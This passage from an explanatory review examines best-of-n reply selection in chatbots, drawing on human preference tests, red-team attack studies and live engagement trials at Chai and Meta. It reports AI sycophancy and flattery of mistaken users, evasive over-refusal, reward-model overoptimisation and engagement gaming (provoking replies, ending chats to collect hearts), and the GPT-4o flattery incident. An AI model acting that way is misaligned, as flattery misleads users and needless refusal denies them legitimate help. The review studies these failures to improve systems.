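However, the system rejected 548 acceptable replies, up from 74, so its approval rate for acceptable replies fell from 95% to 66%. That might suit a service that can pass the user to a human agent, but in an ordinary chatbot it would bring back the needless refusals that Anthropic's early models gave.

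A developer can also use the same scores to save time by keeping the cut-off at zero and stopping after the first 16 candidates if one passes. This cut the average time from 8.0 to 6.2 seconds and still approved 95% of the acceptable replies. It let through 225 unacceptable replies, slightly more than ordinary best-of-32 did.

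## Tests with paid human judges and attackers

In the simulations, one model graded the replies that another had picked. Developers have also tested whether people like the selected replies, by paying workers to compare them with other replies and to attack the systems that chose them.

### Helpfulness with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates

In the most direct test, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a chatbot with 52 billion parameters choose each reply from 1, 4, 16 or 64 candidates, using a reward model of the same size trained only on helpfulness data. At each turn of a conversation, workers saw one reply from each of two systems and picked the better one, which counted as a win for the system that wrote it.

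The researchers turned the wins into Elo scores, a rating method from chess. If system A's score is Δ points higher than system B's, the predicted win rate of A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a 64% win rate, 200 points predicts 76% and 400 predicts 91%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with 174 Elo points to one point of preference score. To compare several systems, the researchers choose the Elo scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

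Workers clearly preferred replies chosen with higher values of k, Anthropic's name for the number of candidates, up to 64. That fits the simulations, where a reasonably good scorer kept improving the average reply at these sizes. But the gain in human preference must be smaller than the scorer's own ranking implies. By that ranking, the best of n replies beats a fresh one with odds of n to 1, which would be a lead of 174 · ln n Elo points, or about 720 for 64 candidates. The 68% win rate with 64 candidates in OpenAI's web-search study corresponds to only about 130 points.

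An ordinary chatbot can show its reply word by word as it writes, but a selecting system has to finish and score every candidate first. Workers might have marked down the slower system or worked out which one it was, so Anthropic held back both replies until both were complete. This made the test a fair comparison of the text, but it also hid a difference in waiting time that real users would notice.

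The researchers also discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, which makes differences look larger. If workers prefer A 50 times and B 30 times, and can't decide 20 times, A's win rate is 62.5% without the undecided cases and 60% if each counts as half a win.

Reinforcement learning seemed to work at least as well as selection from 64 candidates, and it requires generating only one reply. Bai and colleagues call this comparison very rough because the selection test came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings. If the result holds, a service with many users has little reason to generate 64 candidates per message, though selection may still improve replies from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

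The test measured only helpfulness. In the experiments with mixed training data, a helpfulness-only scorer was worse than guessing at picking the safer reply to a harmful request. The system workers liked best at k = 64 might therefore also have been the most dangerous.

### Human ratings of Sparrow and LaMDA

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, DeepMind tested selecting replies from its chatbot, Sparrow, for both helpfulness and rule-following. Raters saw three replies to the same message and chose the best. One came from the system under test and the others from two simpler versions of the chatbot, one that always searched the web and one that never did. Of the 200 opening messages, half were questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and half came from conversations in which workers had asked Sparrow factual questions.

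DeepMind tested three kinds of chatbot: one given only instructions and examples in its prompt, one trained to imitate good replies, and one trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing from eight candidates raised the share of wins for all three. The reinforcement-learning result matters most for current chatbots, because it suggests that selection still helps after a chatbot has been trained on the same scores. The comparison was also slightly tougher in that case, because the version without the full selection step still chose between two replies, one with a web search and one without.

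Selection also seems to have helped Sparrow choose better evidence. When Sparrow backed up an answer with a quotation from the web, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 68% for the version that chose between two candidates.

For the safety test, DeepMind asked each worker to trick the chatbot into breaking one assigned rule, then report whether it had. The full system broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. It used both reinforcement learning and selection, so the 8% doesn't show the effect of selection alone.

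There was no improvement on five rules: those against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against groups (microaggressions), medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these, partly to protect the workers, and web searches often returned convincing support for a reply that broke a rule. A third explanation is that many of the people who chose the best replies had never done the rule-breaking task, so they may have rewarded medical advice without knowing that Sparrow wasn't supposed to give any.

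Google's ratings of LaMDA are harder to use because raters marked its replies against quality and safety criteria instead of choosing between replies. Google also combined ranking with supervised training, so the ratings measure the whole system and can't isolate the benefit of choosing among candidates.

### Attackers against selecting systems

Anthropic's large attack experiment measured only harm. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American workers to try to make chatbots say offensive or dangerous things. The workers made 38,961 attacks, including 3,981 on systems that chose one reply from several.

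There were four kinds of system, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a selecting system built on the second kind
- a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning

Workers didn't know which system they were attacking. At each turn they saw two replies and continued from the more harmful one. The selecting system generated 16 candidate replies and showed the two that its reward model scored as least harmful.

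Showing the attacker two replies is a harder test for selection than ordinary use, in which the user would see only the top reply. On average, the best of 16 candidates is at the 94th percentile of the chatbot's replies and the second best is at the 88th. If the attacker always chose the lower-scoring of the two, the conversation would still continue from about the 88th percentile, compared with an average of the 33rd if the two replies had not been selected by score.

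After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By this measure, the selecting systems were the hardest to attack at every size. The 14 examples alone made no visible difference, so it was the selection step that made these systems harder to attack. Larger selecting systems were no safer than smaller ones, even though the reward model grew along with the chatbot.

The researchers also had a reward model score each conversation by its most harmful reply. On this measure, the largest chatbot trained by reinforcement learning caught up with the system that chose among several replies. The measure is biased towards both systems, because the reward model learned from the same kind of data as the scorer they relied on.

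The workers' own ratings don't have that problem, but people disagreed about what counts as success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 for the five-point rating, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they left out the attacker. None of the reviewed attacks was on a selecting system, so the only human ratings of success for those systems are the attackers' own.

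About 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template, such as asking for an insult that starts with a given letter, because they were paid per batch of conversations. Both could also have distorted the comparison. The main results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for prolific workers and for especially skilled ones.

Selection didn't stop every attack. In one published example, a system using selection answered a harmful question at first and began to object only as the requests got worse. Selection needs at least one decent candidate reply, and there may not be one after several turns of a conversation that is going badly.

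### What the attack test leaves out

The researchers noticed that the selecting systems tended to be harmless by being evasive. They report this as an impression and give no count of evasive replies, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better answers and how much from avoiding the question.

The attack test doesn't distinguish between these. A chatbot that answered "I can't help with that" to everything would have beaten all of Anthropic's systems on it. The evasion appeared even though the scorer was trained on helpfulness comparisons as well as attacks. The labels are a likely cause, since workers on the attack task marked only the worse reply, and the scorer learned from this that few replies are better than a bare refusal.

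It's also unclear whether the evasion was a fault. Refusing to help an attacker is often right. The systems would have been worse chatbots if they had also dodged harmless questions, but the experiment didn't include any.

Researchers now measure this separately, under the name over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* is a good example of the method. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), to give its full title, describes asking a model 500 ordinary questions along with a collection of harmful requests, and combining the two refusal rates into one number. Precision is the share of all refusals that were refusals of harmful requests. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The combined score is

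F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 500 harmless questions and 300 harmful requests. The table compares three invented chatbots.

| Chatbot | Harmful requests refused | Harmless questions refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90% | 5% | 0.91 |
| Cautious | 99% | 30% | 0.80 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |

An attack test would put these three in exactly the opposite order.

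Real training methods show the same pattern. Of the methods compared, R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too, while SafeChain refused fewer harmless questions but gave little protection. The test's harmless questions came from a general collection of instructions and are probably too easy. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, cites two benchmarks built from questions that only sound dangerous, XSTest and OR-Bench, and evidence that models often react to alarming words instead of harmful intent.

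Adding general harmless examples to the training data may not stop a model from refusing harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers found that safety training with such examples still led to strong over-refusal. A model can learn to treat the innocent parts of harmful training requests as warning signs, so the researchers built harmless examples from those parts. With a Llama 2 model, this kept refusals of harmless requests much lower and still improved safety.

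*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes another remedy, training a model with competing rewards to reason through a risky-sounding request before deciding how to answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among open models of its type and size.

These remedies all work through training, and direct measurements of over-refusal under best-of-n selection are scarce. The nearest evidence is the test by Chittepu's team, in which a heavy penalty on harm reduced helpfulness and added little safety. Selection could worsen over-refusal, because it can make a rare kind of reply common if that kind scores highest. If the scorer always ranked refusals first, a chatbot that needlessly refuses a question once in twenty tries would refuse it 56% of the time with 16 candidates. A developer could easily measure this by running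 XSTest with 1, 4 and 16 candidates and counting refusals.

### How much the judges agree

All these tests depend on people who often disagree. Anthropic's researchers and workers chose the same reply in only 63% of about 320 comparisons. If one reply in each pair is better and everyone is equally likely to spot it, 63% agreement implies that each person picks the better reply about 75% of the time. A scorer that always picked the better reply would then match a worker's choice only about 75% of the time.

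Anthropic's reward models come close to that ceiling, and the largest agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Its designers suspected that the 320 comparisons were unusually hard, since the model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set, so the ceiling may be somewhat higher.

Later work with the same dataset is consistent with noisy labels limiting accuracy. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) report test accuracies of 59%, 71.7% and 72.0% for reward models with 410 million, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, respectively, so nearly doubling the size from 7 billion added only 0.3 percentage points. They also found that their reward models scored the two replies in most pairs almost equally, although GPT-4 judged that the difference in quality varied widely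 from pair to pair.

Scorers are less accurate when both replies are good. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on all its helpfulness and harmlessness data, predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the original chatbot, 70% for replies from systems that used selection and 67% for replies from chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues say this is because good replies differ in subtler ways, are rarer in the training data and tend to have similar scores.

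This is a problem for best-of-n, which has to tell the best candidate from the second best. But confusing the two usually does little harm, because if people split 55 to 45 between two replies, the user loses almost nothing by getting the less popular one. Mistakes are serious when the scorer gives the worse reply a much higher score.

In a separate set of test questions, Anthropic found three cases where an honest but unhelpful reply lost to a polished one that was wrong or misleading. In the worst case, a question about American presidential elections, the winning reply said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.

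Overall, the scorer answered 86% of the test questions correctly, against an average of 75% for people. These errors aren't surprising given the training data. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Those choices would do little to train a scorer to penalise invented sources. Adding more candidates raises the chance that one of them contains a convincing invention.

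### Flattery when a reward model picks the reply

People may also reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. This behaviour, called sycophancy, includes praising weak work, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and going along with a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply they chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and workers also rewarded truthfulness.

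The researchers then tested best-of-n directly. They drew 32 replies to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They measured three kinds of flattery as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32:

- **Feedback:** whether the chatbot praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.
- **Answers:** whether its accuracy changed when the user hinted at an answer.
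- **Mimicry:** whether it went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet.

Selection reduced the second and third kinds. Flattery in feedback increased, according to the researchers' summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The difference may arise because the scorer can recognise a wrong fact, but feedback on an argument has no obvious right answer.

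For comparison, the team made a second scorer from the same reward model by inserting a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful replies and the assistant agrees to give them. This version consistently selected less flattering replies than the original. The reward model could evidently distinguish flattery from honesty to some extent, but in normal use it penalized flattery too little. Adding a few lines of text takes almost no effort, so it seems worth trying in any system that selects replies.

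A harder test used 266 common misconceptions, each presented as the belief of a user who asked for a comment. The flattering replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had chosen each one from 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model scored the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time.

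The researchers next told the chatbot to flatter, drew 4,096 replies to each misconception and used the reward model to choose one. This reduced flattery compared with no selection, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen replies were still flattering, against about 25% with an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful replies first. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful reply was among the candidates but the reward model scored a flattering one higher. These results describe a bad case, because no live chatbot draws 4,096 candidates or has instructions to flatter.

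Human judges also sometimes chose flattery over a correction. Sharma and colleagues showed five workers each flattering reply next to a correction with an explanation. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had no internet access, and because they hadn't written the question, they weren't defending a belief of their own.

### Why selection can increase flattery or reduce it

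Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for these mixed effects. Let g be 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other, and let U be the reply's rank among the base chatbot's replies, from 0 to 1. Selecting from n candidates changes the share of flattering replies by

n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if flattering replies tend to have higher values of U^(n−1) than the others. With two candidates, this compares average ranks. As n grows, U^(n−1) shrinks to almost nothing except near the top, so only the highest-scoring replies matter.

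Selecting replies with a scorer that gives flattery low scores on average can therefore still increase flattery. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user. The scorer ranks four fifths of these at the very bottom, but the other fifth are so well written that they take the top 4% of ranks. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 candidates cuts flattery from 20% to 15%, but choosing from 16 raises it to 48%, and choosing from 64 raises it to 93%. A developer who tested only 4 candidates would conclude that selection reduces flattery.

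Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they ran best-of-n, the selected replies agreed with the user more often as n increased on these prompts, and less often on the rest.

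That could explain why Sharma's team found both effects, since the overall result depends on the mix of prompts. Both studies used prompts designed to invite flattery, so the share is probably lower in everyday conversation.

The remedy that follows from the theory is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief, which gives another weighted sum. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman where such a penalty reduced flattery under best-of-n. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and strong selection would favour flattery that the detector misses.

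Three studies from autumn 2026 suggest that human preferences only partly explain why models flatter users. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery at each stage of training for three open models, using three benchmarks. Models already had at least 92% of their later score after learning to follow instructions from example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

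Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every version trained beyond the first stage, in which models learn only to predict text, sometimes dropped its stated answer when the user objected. Models straight from the first stage mostly didn't. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found high rates of giving in at that stage too. Both studies found the habit in models that had learned from example answers, so a system that chooses among replies usually starts with candidates that already flatter the user.

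In the third study, Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to compare how strongly the replies people preferred and those they rejected agreed with the user. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Who chose | Overall margin | Margin for invalid moral or personal claims |
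|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid workers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three groups. Anthropic's workers preferred agreement by about 15 points when the user made a valid factual claim or a valid claim about their own actions, and by just as much when the claim was a contested moral or personal one. Much of their preference for agreement was therefore for agreeing with users who were right, which weakens the view that paid judges simply like flattery. But a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to favor agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

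### How far the judges' preferences reach

The best defence of selection is that people liked the results. Anthropic's workers preferred replies chosen from more candidates, up to 64; DeepMind's raters preferred replies chosen from eight; and OpenAI's judges preferred the best of 64 web-search answers. If scorers' errors and flattery did serious damage at these sizes, some of it should have shown up as lost comparisons. This is a good argument for ordinary requests, but a weaker one for flattery and confident errors, because a judge who is fooled by them will count them as improvements.

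The judges were also closely connected to the scorer's training. Anthropic trained its reward models on data from its own workers, and about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of it. Anthropic had picked this small group for the quality of their writing and the variety of their conversations. A scorer trained mostly on their choices should match their preferences better than other people's.

Anthropic compared chatbots from different points in reinforcement learning and found that, even within this group, the reward model's predictions significantly overestimated how much workers would prefer the later versions. Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers scored the workers' actual conversations instead of a fixed set of test prompts. The test prompts therefore represented real conversations poorly, although they came from the same project. A similar gap would probably appear when replies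 are selected for a new group of users.

Chatbot Arena's visitors are closer to ordinary users than the paid workers are. When the user's moral or personal claim was invalid, the visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, against 3 points for Anthropic's workers. Some of this difference may come from the replies rather than the judges, because the site usually compares two different models. Still, a company that trained its scorer on its own users' votes might get more flattery than Anthropic did. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too agreeable.

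Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that supports it. Anthropic's helpfulness data came from workers judging replies to their own messages, as most users would. A developer could test the idea by having a second group of workers judge the same pairs of replies.

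Paid judges also choose right after reading. They can tell whether a recipe is clear, but they don't cook it to find out whether it works. The workers in Anthropic's helpfulness test made up tasks for the chatbot because it was their job, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The test ended when the conversation did.

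## Trials on live chatbot users

To test whether selecting replies makes people use a chatbot more in their own time, a company can randomly assign some users to the selecting system and others to the base chatbot, then compare what the two groups do. Paid judges' choices can't show this, because judges read replies as a job. Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, ran several such trials. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, report that choosing the best of four replies raised the number of new users still active a month later by up to 30%.

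### The Chai trials

The base chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. The reward model was much smaller, usually a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It predicted how the user would react to a candidate reply, given the recent conversation. By default, the system generated four candidates and showed the one with the highest score.

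Chai didn't pay anyone to compare replies. It trained the reward models on records of what users did in 50 million partial conversations, and tried three kinds of label:

- **Continuation:** whether the user kept sending messages after the reply.
- **Retry:** whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.
- **Stars:** how many stars, from one to four, the user gave the reply.

Chai ran short tests of about 12 hours on a mix of new and existing users and measured the average length of conversations. It put the most promising reward models through longer tests with at least 10,000 new users in each group, and counted how many were still using the app up to 30 days later. One of the longer tests compared the base chatbot with three systems that choose one reply from several. The table gives the changes relative to the base chatbot.

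| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 10 out of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase raises that number to 13. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain any of the three increases, but it could explain the difference between 24.7% and 30.3%.

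The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. One possible reason is that people often stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the last reply, such as being busy or tired. Pressing the retry button is a much clearer sign that the reply was bad. Some replies may also prolong a conversation without making people want to come back, for example by starting an argument.

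Star ratings were less useful. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Predicting three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%, and predicting two or more by 8.7%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters added about 5. Selection also lengthened conversations with a better chatbot, Pygmalion, which is another version of GPT-J. Without selection, conversations with Pygmalion were 16% longer than with Chai's own version. Adding the reward model raised this to 54%, a gain of about 33% over Pygmalion alone and close to the 37% gain for Chai's version. Both chatbots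 are weak by today's standards, so the gain could be smaller for a current model.

Chai counted only conversations with 100 messages or fewer when measuring average conversation length, because a few conversations on the app ran to thousands of messages and would have made the average unstable. This cutoff could understate the gain from selection, a problem the retention measure doesn't have. For example, if selection lengthened a conversation from 90 messages to 200, that conversation would drop out of the average.

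The paper also looks unfinished. Irvine and colleagues left an "X" in place of several numbers, including the margin of error for 16 candidates and the gain under one definition of continuation. A sentence about the retry results breaks off halfway. The retention results are complete, with margins of error, but they come from a company testing its own product, so an independent repeat would make them more convincing.

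### Engagement as a stand-in for usefulness

If people return to an entertainment app a month later, that is reasonable evidence that they enjoyed it, but it is weaker evidence that an assistant was useful. Conversation length can make the worse assistant look better, because someone who gets the right answer to a tax question straight away sends one message, while someone who gets a confusing answer may send five.

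Chai didn't measure whether users were better off, or whether any came to harm. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night counts as a retained user whether they are finding comfort or losing sleep. The trials also didn't measure whether replies became more alike. Each user sees only their own conversations, so retention could rise even if the system began giving everyone similar replies.

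*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), a study of recorded conversations, suggests why it matters which behaviour the reward model predicts. The researchers trained several reward models on millions of messages between the public and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. They used each model to choose one reply from 20 candidates, and paid workers compared the chosen replies with the base chatbot's. They also used GPT-3.5 to label the replies' behaviour, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time.

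When the reward model predicted whether the user would reply, workers liked the selected replies no better than the unselected ones. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suspect that such replies provoke people into answering. When the reward model instead predicted a joyful answer of at least five words, workers preferred the selected replies by 9.5 percentage points, and the share of controversial replies fell to 8.5%. Chai's continuation label is close to the one that made BlenderBot's replies more controversial and unfriendly. Nobody checked whether replies on Chai's app changed in the same way, but such a change would fit the small gain in retention.

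Meta later tested a different signal, heart reactions, on live users of its Meta AI assistant. Users give these hearts, called Love Reactions, to about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They used best-of-4 selection only during training, to pick the replies the chatbot would learn from. They then randomly assigned users to one of three trained chatbots.

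| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Over the same range, the chatbot's average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot with the highest weight learned to end conversations. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed nonsense. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

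Training on hearts therefore made the chatbot more likely to end conversations, while a reward model that predicts continuation gives higher scores to replies that prolong them. Both signals are meant to measure satisfaction. Users who gave more hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, but this is only a correlation, and happy users may do more of both. The helpfulness score is also limited because it comes from a model trained on paid annotators' choices. Still, this result is the most direct evidence from a live product that engagement can rise as measured helpfulness falls.

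### Waiting time and computing costs

Chai also tested larger candidate sets. Conversations were 6.9% longer with 8 candidates than with 4, and 13.6% longer with 16 than with 4. Each doubling of the number of candidates therefore added about 7% to conversation length, but also doubled the computation needed to generate them.

To measure the effect of waiting by itself, Chai delayed replies. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and two extra seconds shortened them by 6.1%. If longer delays also shorten conversations by about 3% per second, a delay of a little over two seconds would cancel the gain from increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 8, and about four and a half seconds would cancel the gain from increasing it to 16. Chai kept the number at 4 as a compromise between quality, cost and speed. Chai Research explains in a blog post about the project that it couldn't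 test 32 or more because replies would have taken too long.

The delay depends on how busy the servers are. With enough spare capacity, a system can generate all the candidates at once, and the user waits only for the slowest one and the scoring. On a busy server, some candidates must be queued, and the delay grows with the number of candidates. Sixteen candidates might add a fraction of a second at night and several seconds at the busiest time of day.

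Choosing among several candidates takes more computing even if it doesn't add delay. The Chai blog post mentions more than 70 million replies a day. Choosing each from four candidates would mean generating more than 280 million replies and discarding more than 210 million. Selection could also reduce retries, which users requested for about 20% of replies. Lowering that share by 8%, as in the retention trial, would save about 1.1 million retries a day, far fewer than the number of discarded candidates.

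### Ways to reduce the cost

A system can save computation by drawing more candidates only when the first ones are poor. The threshold rule that Beirami's team analysed draws one reply at a time and stops once one scores above the threshold. With the threshold at a rank of 0.6, it needs 2.5 replies on average to match the average rank of the best of 4, which saves 37.5% of the computation. But a user whose first few replies scored badly would wait several times as long.

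Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, limit the wait by allowing only two batches. The system generates the first batch, scores it and notes how long it took. If the best reply so far has rank u, a second batch of N replies improves the rank by an expected

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

If the best reply in the first batch has a rank of 0.60, generating eight more would raise the best rank by 0.29 on average, compared with only 0.009 if it has a rank of 0.95. The system generates the second batch only if this gain is worth more than the extra computation and waiting. A slow first batch usually means the server is busy, so the system then requires a larger gain.

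A real system has to estimate the ranks from the scores, which loses much of the benefit. In simulations with four chatbots and three reward models, the method matched the average rank of the best of 40 candidates with 10.1% fewer replies when waiting carried no penalty. With exact ranks, it would have saved 25%. The next table gives the combined savings in computation and waiting when waiting is penalized.

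| How the waiting time behaves | A second costs as much as 10 replies | A second costs as much as 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Same for any number of candidates | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partly grows with the number | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to the number | 14.0% | 28.2% |

The method has not yet run on a live server. It is most useful on an overloaded server, but Jacobson and colleagues expect most servers to fall near the middle row, where the saving is small.

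An earlier method, from *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025), divides a fixed amount of computation among many messages. It draws a few replies to every message, estimates from their scores which messages would benefit most from more replies, and uses the remaining computation on those messages. The results were competitive with those from dividing 20% more computation equally. This suits a company that has a batch of messages to process overnight. A live user sends one message at a time, so there are no other messages to share the computation with. Jacobson's team points out that the method would then use all the computation anyway and take twice as long.

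Another approach, Speculative Rejection, scores the candidates partway through and stops generating those that look unpromising. ST-BoN instead keeps the candidate whose early internal activity is most similar to that of the others. The earlier weak candidates can be identified, the less text the system has to generate. Stopping half of 16 candidates at the midpoint reduces the text generated by a quarter, and stopping 12 of them after the first quarter reduces it by 56%. But stopping early could discard a reply that starts slowly and ends well, and ST-BoN's preference for similarity makes unusual replies less likely to be chosen.

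Training the chatbot to imitate the selected replies saves the most per message. It cuts the cost of generation by 75% compared with 4 candidates and by 94% compared with 16. Developers have to check whether the trained chatbot matches the selecting system, and they have to pay for the training. One round took Han's team one to two days on 256 high-end graphics processors, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours, which is probably cheap for an app that sends tens of millions of replies a day. Chai planned a similar approach, using reinforcement learning to get the quality of best-of-n selection from a single reply.

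### Selection in the training of Meta's social chatbots

Meta has used this kind of selection for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the chatbot behind these characters, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. For each new version, Meta generated several replies to each of many recent user messages and added the top-scoring reply to the training data if its score was above a threshold.

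Some of the chosen replies came from a model with 405 billion parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter chatbot that users talk to could learn from answers that would have been too expensive to generate live. Reinforcement learning followed, with the preference score as the main reward. This selection happens before release. Once the chatbot is live, automatic safety checks can reject an unsafe reply, but they do not choose the best of several.

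Meta relied less on users' behaviour than Chai did. Its main reward model learned from trained annotators' comparisons of replies, because the team found behavioural data too noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up only to help choose replies for training.

Meta compared each new version with the current one for seven days, usually giving each to 10% of users. Engagement rose in seven of the eight tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (the average share of days on which people used the chatbot) and 19.4% in depth (the amount of use among people who used it at all). Depth is harder to interpret, because a version that attracts many occasional users can lower the average even if nobody uses it less.

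These gains don't isolate the effect of selection, because the versions also differed in their training methods and features. Image generation alone, for example, raised breadth by 1.7%. Some changes probably made the chatbot more useful, since needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% and the chatbot broke its character's instructions much less often. However, the version ready for launch solved 50.5% of problems on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. That may not matter to someone chatting with a fictional character, but it is another sign that a chatbot can become more engaging without becoming more useful in general.

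Version 12, the one failure, looks like a case of overoptimisation. It won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor when scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, the highest win rate up to then. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, had given Version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. The chatbot also used far more emojis than before. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

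Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from that batch 61% of the time. On the next three batches, from October to December, it scored between 50% and 51%, no better than guessing. Preferences may have shifted, or the newer chatbots' replies may have been harder to tell apart. A company that selects replies live would therefore need to keep collecting comparisons and retraining its reward model.

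### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Engagement tests can also miss a serious fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. The update added a new reward to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

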